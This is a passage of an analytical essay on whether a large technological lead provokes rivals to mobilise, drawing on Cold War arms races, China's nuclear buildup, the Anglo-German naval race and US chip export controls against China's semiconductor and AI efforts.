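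Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from another invasion, so the missile balance wasn't his only motive for putting missiles there. But the decision fits the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a hostile laggard gambles if it still has some chance of success. A large gap that would take years to close made a risky shortcut more attractive. The gamble is more troubling than the later Soviet build-up for a leader worried about provoking its rival, because it brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

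### Were the two sides reacting to each other?

Robert McNamara, secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968, gave the best-known statement of the view that a leader's build-up provokes its rival. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, he said that the United States had been unsure in 1961 how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, so it built a great many as insurance. It ended up with more than it had planned or needed. Soviet planners saw this and probably feared that the United States might one day be able to destroy their forces in a first strike, so they built more missiles too. McNamara called this the "action-reaction phenomenon".

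The argument is that America overbuilt because it overestimated the Soviet threat, and that the Soviet Union then responded to the American build-up. The claim that a large lead provokes rivals depends only on the second part, because it is about how the country that is behind responds.

Wohlstetter (1974), a nuclear strategist, complained that people used arms race theories as "blunt instruments" in political debate without checking them against the historical record. Wohlstetter compared American defence secretaries' forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber forces with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The Soviet force exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 of 51 cases and the top of the range in 42. On average, the number of missiles grew at least twice as much as the forecasts had implied.

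If American officials kept underestimating Soviet forces, exaggerated fear can't have driven American policy in those years. This is strong evidence against the first half of McNamara's argument as a general rule, but it doesn't fully refute the account of 1961, when the missile gap was a fresh memory and the forecasts that Wohlstetter studied had barely begun.

The same numbers are much weaker evidence about the second half, because a Soviet leadership determined to escape American superiority would also have built more than the Americans expected. A more serious difficulty for the view that the Soviets were only reacting to being behind is that they kept building ICBMs after the United States stopped adding them in 1967, until they were well ahead in that category. If being behind had been the only motive, Soviet effort should have fallen as the two sides drew level.

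Soviet planners might not have thought they had caught up, because America still had more bombers, was ahead in submarine-launched missiles and had begun fitting several warheads to each missile. They also had to consider China, Britain and France. Still, this history gives little assurance that a smaller American lead would have led to a milder Soviet response.

A related dispute is whether restraint by one country encourages restraint by others. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action Reaction” Arms Race Narrative* (2021) argues against the belief that rivals will hold back if the United States does. In another publication that year, the institute argued that American inaction had sometimes encouraged rivals to build more. It cites nuclear testing, saying Russia did not reciprocate American restraint. The institute is defending American nuclear programmes against the charge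 that they cause arms races, so it has reason to select examples of failed restraint. Those examples still count against any simple rule that a leader can slow a rival by slowing down itself.

The United States became alarmed in the 1970s even though its arsenal and the Soviet Union's were roughly level. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes how Soviet modernisation made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable and helped turn a period of improving relations into confrontation. Podvig thinks the vulnerability was not real. The alarm therefore arose at a gap small enough that, if modest leads are safe, it should not have provoked a rival.

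### China's nuclear expansion

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and stayed far behind the United States for more than half a century. It had about 220 warheads in 2020, or 5 to 6 percent of the American or Russian stockpile, according to *China’s misunderstood nuclear expansion* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the current figure at about 620. Since March 2020, China has been building 320 ICBM silos in three fields, and it is adding another 30 elsewhere.

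The United States still has far more nuclear warheads than China. It had 5,177 in 2025, including retired warheads awaiting dismantling, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, but it has dropped an earlier projection of about 1,500 by 2035 and says Chinese production slowed in 2024. Even 1,500 would be less than half the current American stockpile, which excludes the retired warheads.

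These figures are estimates, and some of the warheads may be meant for missiles that are not yet in service. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's total of just over 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Commercial satellite images haven't shown widespread loading of missiles there.

China's slow nuclear buildup during the Cold War is a problem for the provocation argument. If a larger lead brings a stronger response, China should have expanded its arsenal quickly when the United States had thousands of warheads and China had a few hundred at most. American intelligence expected faster growth than occurred. Kristensen and colleagues note that the Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it might have more than 460 by 2020. Both projections were far too high. According to Wohlstetter,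 American forecasters made the opposite error about the Soviet Union and underestimated its buildup.

#### Why did China act when it did?

Drawing on Chinese-language sources, Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023) argue in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* that China wants a secure second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. Chinese strategists have come to fear that American non-nuclear weapons could threaten China's nuclear forces. They also worry more about limited American nuclear use in a regional war, as the region's conventional military balance has shifted and America has developed less powerful nuclear weapons.

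By this account, China responded to particular capabilities that might stop it from retaliating. The number of American warheads mattered little, and it had fallen greatly since the Cold War. The location of the silos fits this explanation, since Kristensen and colleagues find that the silos are deeper inland than nearly all of China's other ICBM bases, out of reach of American conventional cruise missiles.

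Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, gives an explanation closer to the provocation argument. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Zhao thinks China expanded its arsenal largely because it believed its apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. In his account, China hoped a larger arsenal would undermine American confidence. An essay in Foreign Affairs likewise ranks fear of a more powerful Washington as China's top concern. On this view, China's weaker position mattered mainly because the United States seemed to be exploiting it.

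Experts disagree about what is driving China's nuclear buildup. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, contrasts technical causes with political ones and reports that Chinese officials have consistently said China and the United States should stabilise their political relationship before dealing with nuclear weapons. Kroenig (2022), in *Arms racing under nuclear tripolarity*, doubts that China was reacting to American nuclear forces, because the systems it is building don't look like a response to them. He finds little evidence of action-reaction arms racing anywhere since the Cold War, though he thinks it could begin as three large nuclear powers compete.

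The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* asks why China waited so long to build a more robust force. Money is part of any plausible answer, because China's economy was about twelve times as large in 2020 as in 2000 in dollar terms. A government that had long wanted a safer arsenal could now buy one without giving up much else, even if its view of America had not changed.

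### Germany and the British navy

Germany trailed Britain in the naval race before the First World War and eventually gave way. It had begun a major programme of battleship building in 1898, when Britain had by far the largest navy in the world. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would avoid fighting it for fear of being left weak against other rivals. He did not expect to match the British navy.

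In 1906, Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made its predecessors nearly obsolete. This devalued Britain's own large stock of older ships and left Germany much closer to parity in modern battleships. In 1908, Germany raised its building rate to four large warships a year. This fits the contest models, in which effort rises when the gap narrows.

Britain and Germany could easily see the gap between their fleets, since large warships take years to build and both parliaments voted the money in public. Britain responded in 1909 by approving eight new ships in one year. In March 1912, Winston Churchill, the minister for the navy, announced that Britain would keep a 60 percent advantage over Germany's existing programme and build two ships for every one that Germany added to it. By then, Germany's building rate had dropped to about two ships a year. In February 1913, Tirpitz told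 a parliamentary committee that a British advantage of 16 to 10 was acceptable.

The Anglo-German naval race is probably the historical case most favorable to a leader that wants to discourage its rival. Britain held a clear lead, promised to restore it whenever Germany narrowed it, and could afford to do so because it was better than Germany at raising taxes. Each extra German ship would have done almost nothing to improve Germany's position.

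But Germany also needed money more urgently for its army. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905, France was strengthening its army, and the Balkan wars of 1912–13 weakened Germany's position in the east. In 1913, Germany expanded its army by more than 100,000 soldiers. It might have reduced its naval effort even if Britain had been less determined.

Germany remained a threat to its neighbours after it gave up the naval race. It moved resources to the army, and in 1914 it went to war with Russia, France and Britain. A rival discouraged from competing in one field may compete harder in another.

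### American primacy after 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had a larger military lead than any great power in modern history. By the mid-2000s, it accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending. For about two decades, the other major powers did rather little to build up their forces or form alliances against the United States, though many scholars of international relations had expected this kind of *balancing*.

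In *World Out of Balance* (2008), the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that the size of the United States' lead was itself one reason other countries did not try to match it. Countries try to prevent any one state from becoming dominant, but once a state is far enough ahead, catching up costs too much and takes too long. A country that tried would also alarm its own neighbours long before it could worry the United States, which is an ocean away. If they are right, a larger lead makes competition less likely above some threshold, which is almost the opposite of what the provocation argument predicts.

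Other explanations fit the same facts. Russia's economy shrank by about 40 percent in the 1990s, so it could not have competed even if it had wanted to. Europe and Japan were allies that America protected. Russia and China had nuclear weapons, which made an American invasion very unlikely, and China was growing rich by trading with America. A large lead might have met far more resistance if the leading country had been closer to its rivals or less welcome to them.

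#### The doctrine of dissuasion

The George W. Bush administration adopted the idea of discouraging competitors as policy, aiming to show them that a race was hopeless before they entered it. The Pentagon's defence review of September 2001 aimed to *dissuade* other countries from future military competition, as distinct from deterring them from attacking. The National Security Strategy of September 2002 said American forces would be "strong enough to dissuade potential adversaries" from building up in the hope of equalling or surpassing American power.

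China was the obvious test of the 2002 strategy, which warned that China was following "an outdated path" by seeking advanced military capabilities. Over the following decade, China's official defence budget grew by more than 10 percent almost every year. In 2007, China destroyed one of its own satellites in a test, showing that it could threaten the satellites that American forces depend on. It also built missiles designed to hit aircraft carriers. By 2020, it had more warships than the United States, though American ships were larger on average.

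Dissuasion did not stop this build-up, but it may have influenced its direction. China avoided contests in which America was strongest, such as large fleets of carriers and long-range bombers, and looked for cheaper weapons that would make those fleets vulnerable. It also did not try to build a much larger nuclear force for nearly two decades, but that is hard to attribute to the doctrine, because China had already been content with a small arsenal for almost forty years.

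China's higher spending isn't good evidence of provocation either. Independent estimates put its military spending near 2 percent of its economy throughout the period, so the budget grew mainly because the economy did. These totals show little mobilisation, although large shifts within the military budget wouldn't be visible in them.

The measures that accompanied the doctrine may have provoked China more than the lead itself did. In 2002, the United States withdrew from the treaty that limited missile defences. A defence that could stop only a few missiles did not threaten Russia's large arsenal, but it could have intercepted the few Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. Chinese experts have complained about American missile defences ever since, and their complaints directly concern the second-strike capability that Fravel and colleagues describe.

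### Races that never started

All these cases come from a sample biased towards laggards that mobilised. Mobilisation leaves behind budgets, factories, weapons and memoirs, and historians call the result an arms race. A laggard that looks at the gap and decides not to compete may leave no record of that decision, especially if it never held a formal meeting about it.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 countries fall far behind a rival and 10 of them mobilise. Historians write about all 10, but about only 2 of the 90 that gave up. In the histories, 10 of the 12 countries that fell far behind mobilised, or 83 percent, when the true figure is 10 percent. If 30 of another 100 countries mobilised after falling only slightly behind, large leads would have made mobilisation less likely than small leads did, but the histories would not show this.

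The cases here can show that a large lead doesn't always provoke a rival and doesn't always discourage one, but not how often either happens. To test the provocation argument properly, you would need a list of rivals that were behind, including those facing small leads, chosen without knowing how they responded.

A second bias works in the opposite direction. A lead can be large because the rival isn't trying. The American nuclear lead over China lasted for decades partly because Chinese leaders thought a small force was enough. Someone comparing many pairs of countries would therefore find large leads alongside low effort, and might mistakenly conclude that the leads had discouraged the rivals.

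Looking at one country over time reduces both problems but doesn't remove them. Gilpatric's speech is famous partly because a missile build-up followed. Officials have often announced their country's superiority, and few people study the speeches that weren't followed by a build-up.

### Shock, vulnerability and the size of the gap

With those limits in mind, it is still useful to compare how long each laggard that mobilised had put up with its position.

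| Laggard | How far behind | How long it had been behind | What preceded the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945 | About four years | About three years | Hiroshima |
| United States, 1957 | Less than four months | Weeks | Sputnik |
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | One ICBM to America's eight | Since 1945, in nuclear forces overall | Public exposure, then the Cuban crisis |
| China, 2020 | One warhead to America's 17 to 20 | 56 years | Worse relations and new American weapons |

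The shortest lead produced one of the fastest responses, and China tolerated the largest ratio for the longest time. Because the rows measure different things, they can't show exactly how effort varies with the size of a lead. But they don't support the idea that a lead of a few months is safe.

The shock of the atomic bombings in 1945 and Sputnik in 1957 explains the timing of rivals' responses better than the size of the lead does. Both events were sudden, public and impossible to dismiss as disinformation, and both proved that the technology worked. A modest lead wouldn't prevent that kind of shock. Revealing progress gradually might soften it, although Stalin had received secret reports on the bomb for years and did little with them.

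Vulnerability explains both the Chinese and Soviet buildups better than shock does. No single shock caused China's expansion, and shock doesn't explain why the Soviet Union kept building missiles for a decade after Gilpatric's speech. A government that doubts it could retaliate after an attack has a reason to keep spending until the doubt is gone, and it may then stop well short of parity. This would explain how China could tolerate a huge American lead for so long and then expand its arsenal when the American one was far smaller than it had once been.

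The size of a lead can still matter if it makes a rival vulnerable. An American advantage of eight to one in ICBMs worried Soviet planners partly because their small force might not survive a first strike. The same ratio between two large, well-hidden arsenals would matter much less. Missile defences can also make a rival vulnerable, even if the number of warheads stays the same. If AI works the same way, Beijing might tolerate a two-year lead in AI for writing software but respond strongly to a two-month lead in AI for finding submarines.

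## Did cutting off chips speed up China's own chip programme?

In earlier arms races, governments often responded more to a new vulnerability than to the size of a rival's lead. American chip controls exposed such a vulnerability, because China's AI companies depended on hardware that Washington could withhold. Critics such as Baums and Triolo argue that the controls backfired by pushing China to make its own chips.

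There is fairly good evidence that cutting off chips led China to put more money and people into making its own than it otherwise would have, although much of that effort began after American actions in 2018 and 2019, before the main controls. The evidence that China now makes more and better chips than it otherwise would is much weaker, at least for AI chips.

### What the United States restricted

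In April 2018, the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its American suppliers. That year it also began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits onto silicon. No other company sells EUV machines. In 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms can't supply without a licence. In 2020, it stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's chips.

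The October 2022 rules applied to the whole of China. They barred sales of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. They also barred sales of equipment for making advanced chips. The US government closed several loopholes a year later, according to *Collateral Damage*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In December 2024, it restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In April 2025, it blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules.

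In December 2025, President Trump changed course and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. By then, Washington had changed the rules so often that Chinese buyers doubted any American chip would stay available.

### Chinese effort before and after 2022

| Measure | Before October 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund | 139 billion yuan (2014), 204 billion (2019) | 344 billion yuan (2024) |
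| Chinese-made share of China's market for chipmaking tools | 10–15% | 25% (2024), 35% (2025) |
| China's share of ASML's immersion lithography deliveries | 26% (2022 as a whole) | 60–70% (early 2024 to early 2026) |
| EUV lithography | Recruitment of experts abroad from 2019 | Prototype in early 2025, no working chips yet |

The chip fund is the weakest evidence of a change in 2022. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from ITIF, another Washington think tank, lists the fund's three rounds, which came five years apart. The second was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. If the third had also grown by 47 percent, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, which is about 45 billion yuan ($6 billion) less than its actual size. That difference is small compared with the $150 billion in public money that CSIS's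 *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* estimates has gone into Chinese chips since 2014. The second round also came a year after the ZTE case, so it may have been partly a response to supplies being cut off.

China's market for chipmaking tools changed more sharply. The state had supported Chinese toolmakers since 2014, but chip factories bought little from them because foreign tools were better. By 2025, Chinese tools had reached 35 percent of the market, above the government's target of 30 percent. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) reports the same rise.

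Chinese toolmakers have gained most where the technology is easier. They supply about 40 percent of the Chinese market for etching and thin-film deposition tools, and CSIS thinks their gains probably come from factories making older kinds of chip. In lithography, they had only 0.2 percent of the world market in 2025 (Dohmen and Feldgoise 2026, *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*).

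#### Stockpiling foreign machines

China was also buying foreign equipment much faster. A Russian trade report, *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), cites an American research centre's estimate that Chinese chipmakers had about 343 immersion lithography machines by the start of 2026. These machines are a generation behind EUV but can still make 7-nanometre chips, the kind Huawei uses for AI. About 270 were of one model, the NXT:1980i, and two-thirds of those had arrived in 2024 and 2025. Chinese chipmakers spent over $13 billion in those two years.

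With enough supporting equipment, one NXT:1980i could help produce more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips a year, so fifteen would be enough for all the AI chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026. China's factories make many other chips too, but the research centre still judges that China has bought far more machines than it currently needs. The purchases make sense as insurance against further controls. They count as effort on China's own chip programme, although in the short run they made China more dependent on ASML.

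#### The EUV project

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes the clearest case of mobilisation. In a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine by early 2025. It generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip by December 2025. Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes. Some recruits work under false names, and about 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild lithography machines while cameras film their desks. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

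This project began well before October 2022. Reuters calls the prototype the culmination of a six-year effort, and China started offering chip experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan in 2019. By then Washington was already trying to keep EUV machines out of China, where the chipmaker SMIC had reportedly ordered one in April 2018. The timing suggests that this earlier attempt to block EUV machines, rather than the 2022 rules, led China to start the project.

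ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that if China manages it in five, it will be partly because ASML has already shown that the method works. Chinese engineers can also study old ASML machines and salvage their parts.

### What the effort has produced

Huawei's output is growing quickly but is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its 2026 output is equivalent in processing power to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022, while Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

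McGuire, writing after the H200 decision, similarly estimated Huawei's output at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, and considered this very aggressive because it was twice the highest public estimate. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei did make that many. Huawei has done better than most analysts expected, but its output is still small compared with Nvidia's.

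Some of Huawei's growth also comes from foreign parts. A teardown found that the Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025, contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. ITIF had used the 910C as an example of China closing the gap. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

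Huawei's biggest known AI sites are growing fast too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, up from 19,000 in June 2025. The site uses Huawei's own chips and cost about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI separately estimated that month that Horinger had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

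Huawei was in a stronger position before it lost access to TSMC. In Senate subcommittee testimony titled *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) notes that Huawei launched a 7-nanometre AI chip in 2019, a year before Nvidia sold one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip is now about four years behind Nvidia's. SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, still can't make chips much more advanced than 7 nanometres.

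#### Why market shares can mislead

Chinese companies' share of their home chip market can rise without them making more chips, if foreign companies sell less there. People who think the controls backfired often point to this rising share. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and its market share fell to 34 percent. Huawei shipped 572,000.

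If Nvidia had sold as many chips as it did a year earlier, and its rivals' sales had been what they actually were, Nvidia's share would have been about 48 percent. The fall in Nvidia's sales therefore accounts for about 14 percentage points of its rivals' combined share. China became more self-sufficient by this measure partly because it had fewer chips.

China has had better results with older kinds of chip. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) describes Chinese factories running at full capacity, raising prices and making money on these chips. But China has not closed the gap in lithography or the most advanced chips, which matter most for AI.

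### Did the controls cause the change?

Baums describes Chinese companies' preference for foreign chips, which had survived decades of pressure from Beijing. CSIS argues that the controls weakened that preference, because a company relying on foreign chips could now suddenly lose its supply. Buying from Chinese suppliers became a sensible precaution, and the orders gave those suppliers the money and experience to improve.

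ITIF agrees that the controls speed up China's progress, and adds that banning American chips gives Chinese companies a bigger market at home. But it mainly objects to restricting chips. It supports limits on the most advanced chipmaking equipment, especially EUV machines, because it considers equipment easier to control than chips.

Allen, who also works at CSIS, accepts that the controls made Chinese leaders and companies want self-reliance more. After the ZTE case, Xi Jinping treated it as a turning point in his speeches, and the central government told local governments to do everything in their power to promote chips. In 2019, the memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its production, which involved more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it feared that they would come.

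But Allen argues that wanting self-reliance does not necessarily mean achieving it faster. China came to dominate solar cells without any American controls on the equipment for making them, and Tesla helped build the Chinese supply chain that now serves its competitors in electric cars. Chinese companies might likewise have learned more about chipmaking if American toolmakers had kept training them. Before October 2022, those toolmakers helped plan factories, install machines and fix problems, and sometimes did research for Chinese clients.

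Allen also cites a September 2024 analysis by Bernstein Research, which found that China had progressed most in the simpler parts of the industry, regardless of the extent of the controls. Bernstein thought China might miss its 2025 goal for chipmaking equipment. According to CSIS's figures, China beat that goal, which is slight evidence against the view that the controls made no difference to the pace of its progress.

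Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that China's chip drive began years before the controls, and that there is little sign it will challenge American and allied leadership in compute. Its forecasts for Huawei match McGuire's, so they aren't independent confirmation. Companies and governments have reasons to favour one reading. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI labs and wants tighter controls, while Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and has argued that shutting it out helps its Chinese rivals. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials call the controls futile to influence American policy.

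People in the Chinese industry have said that the controls hurt it. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem" and that the ban on advanced chips was. Reuters' sources said the restrictions had for years slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency and had limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

These accounts are compatible if the controls affected parts of the industry differently. They gave toolmakers new customers but deprived chipmakers of the best tools and AI companies of the best chips. On this view, China might reach self-sufficiency sooner in simpler chips, but later in AI chips, than it would have without the controls.

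### Studies of firms that lost a supplier

Economists have tried to measure these effects by comparing firms that lost access to foreign goods or partners with similar firms that didn't. The results depend on what the firms lost.

The most favourable evidence for the backfire view comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials proposed controlling 77 product categories, then dropped 18. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after the rule.

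The controls cut affected firms' imports of the products by about 90 percent from the United States and by 55 percent from the whole world. These firms then increased their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent, compared with the other group. Chinese companies that supplied the controlled products responded even more strongly, and their patent applications related to those products rose by 361 percent.

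The comparison is imperfect. Officials dropped products that had less military value or that other countries could supply, so those industries might have developed differently anyway. The 2007 rule also covered a much wider range of goods than advanced chips, and many of those goods were probably easier to copy.

#### Blacklisted firms

*Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared 182 Chinese firms on the US Entity List with similar unlisted firms. After listing, a firm produced fewer patents, and later inventors cited those patents less. The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listing a firm also slightly reduced patenting by other Chinese firms in its field.

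Another study of the Entity List, *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that blacklisted manufacturers raised their research intensity by 16.6 percent in the following year, partly because the government subsidised them. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of sales, so it can rise because sales fall. If spending did rise, these firms may have been putting more money into research and getting less from it.

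Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in fields that supply technology to blacklisted fields, which agrees with what Liu and colleagues found about suppliers. Cutting off a product creates an opening for domestic companies that can make it, and the growth of Chinese toolmakers since 2022 fits this pattern. Losing a collaborator mostly removes a source of knowledge, which is consistent with SMIC's difficulty in moving beyond 7 nanometres.

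None of these studies shows how much the controls changed China's total effort. Suppose each firm that lost its imports hired ten engineers from a firm that didn't. A study comparing the two groups would find a gap of 20 engineers between each pair of firms, even though China had no more engineers than before.

#### Rare earths

In 2010, after a territorial dispute with Japan, China tightened its own limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in magnets, catalysts and electronics. Prices rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) compared industries that relied heavily on hard-to-replace rare earths with those that relied on them less.

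Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average to China's rare-earth restrictions produced 7.4 percent more patents for using rare earths efficiently or replacing them. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, so the industries that the restrictions should have hurt most did better than others. Inside China, where rare earths remained plentiful, the study found no clear effect on patents or exports.

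Alfaro and colleagues' explanation is that rare earths are hard to replace. A company that needs magnets for its motors can't easily use more labour instead, so if the price of magnets rises tenfold, a design that needs half as much magnet material becomes much more valuable. In their model, such innovation offsets most of the damage that the restrictions would otherwise do to other countries.

Chinese AI companies have a similar reason to get more out of scarce chips, and ITIF cites Chinese research on doing so. But finding more efficient methods takes a lot of compute, as Anthropic emphasises, whereas a carmaker can design a motor that needs less rare earth without first using much of it.

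The surge in rare-earth patents disappeared after 2015, when China relaxed its restrictions following a World Trade Organization ruling. If Chinese chip policy worked the same way, Beijing's drive to develop its own chips should have weakened once American chips were on sale again.

### What Beijing did when chips came back on sale

Beijing had an early chance to ease its push for domestic chips when Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in the summer of 2025, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in its second quarter. That is weak evidence of Beijing's attitude, because the quarter ended in July and the American ban covered most of it.

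McGuire thought China's refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips, since its companies badly needed any chips they could get. Whatever Beijing's motive, Washington then offered a better chip.

The H200 is a stronger test. In January 2026, the United States stopped presuming it would refuse applications to export the chip and began reviewing them case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, including a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half of Nvidia's American sales of the chip, testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, and a 25 percent tariff on chips passing through the country.

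Few H200s reached China in the following months. In July, the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that the number so far was very small, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Beijing began allowing limited deliveries in August under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of the chips companies were allowed to buy had to be kept outside mainland China.

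By November, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had roughly two-thirds of the processing power of Huawei's estimated output for the year. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, but did not explain why.

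Chinese companies still wanted American hardware. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that the export rules allow. This counts against CSIS's claim that the fear of losing access made AI companies prefer Chinese chips, because Beijing then wouldn't need to keep American ones out. But a severe shortage could also explain the orders, since a company that can't get enough chips might buy from anyone.

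So reopening sales did not lead Beijing to relax. Beijing let companies import some H200s to train models, but wanted them to run those models on Chinese chips. McGuire's bargaining explanation looks weaker than it did in 2025, because Beijing kept restricting imports after it got a much better offer. It may still be holding out for an even better one, though.

This doesn't show that the original controls had no effect. China has already lost its supply once, so it has good reason to doubt that a new offer will last, particularly one with so many conditions. Allen argues that no American policy could now persuade China to give up on replacing American chips. He compares the offer of chips to an offer of American nuclear submarines, which China would buy and copy while continuing to build its own. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*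 quotes Chinese industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls.

The contrast with rare earths may be due to who made the decision. Carmakers looked for substitutes when rare earths were expensive and lost interest when prices fell. Chinese AI companies might do the same with chips if they could choose, but the Chinese government is choosing for them, and it is concerned about whether the country can be cut off again.

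### Denial without a lead

Cutting a country off can provoke effort even when that country isn't behind. Japan, Europe and the United States were among the world's most advanced manufacturers in 2010, yet their companies responded strongly when China restricted rare earths. Liu and colleagues compared firms within one country that had lost access to particular products with firms that hadn't. American technology in general was equally far ahead of both groups, so the difference in the firms' research came from the lost access.

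Huawei is a less clear example. In 2018, it launched a 7-nanometre phone chip within weeks of Apple's. It was close to the frontier in chip design when the US cut it off, but China was far behind in manufacturing, so Huawei needed TSMC. Huawei's later effort to build a Chinese supply chain could be a response to that weakness as well as to the cut-off. Still, China had been behind in manufacturing for decades, and the recruitment drive for chip experts and YMTC's campaign began only after the ZTE case.

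Being behind was enough to prompt some effort. China set up its chip fund in 2014, four years before that case. It also spent heavily on solar cells and electric cars, so the fund may reflect a general ambition to lead in important industries more than alarm at a rival. Either way, only the cutoff led Chinese factories to buy many Chinese tools.

After October 2022, China's reaction to the chip controls is hard to separate from its reaction to the American lead in AI. The controls limited China's compute, which helped American companies stay ahead, so a Chinese official who worried about one had reason to worry about the other. A better test of whether a large lead provokes rivals would be how Beijing responded when American AI models suddenly improved but the chip rules stayed the same.

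## Has China mobilised more when American AI pulled ahead?

American companies have made their lead in AI suddenly obvious three times: with AlphaGo in 2016 and 2017, ChatGPT in late 2022 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If a larger lead makes a rival mobilise, China's government should have stepped up its effort after each one.

Chinese companies changed direction quickly, at least after ChatGPT and Mythos, but a change in what the government did is harder to find. Most of the large state programmes that followed were already in preparation, and the biggest burst of new commitments came in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the American lead look smaller. As of December 2026, there is no public sign of a Chinese crash programme to build the most advanced AI.

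### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two months later, China's cabinet published the country's first national AI plan, with the goal of leading the world by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

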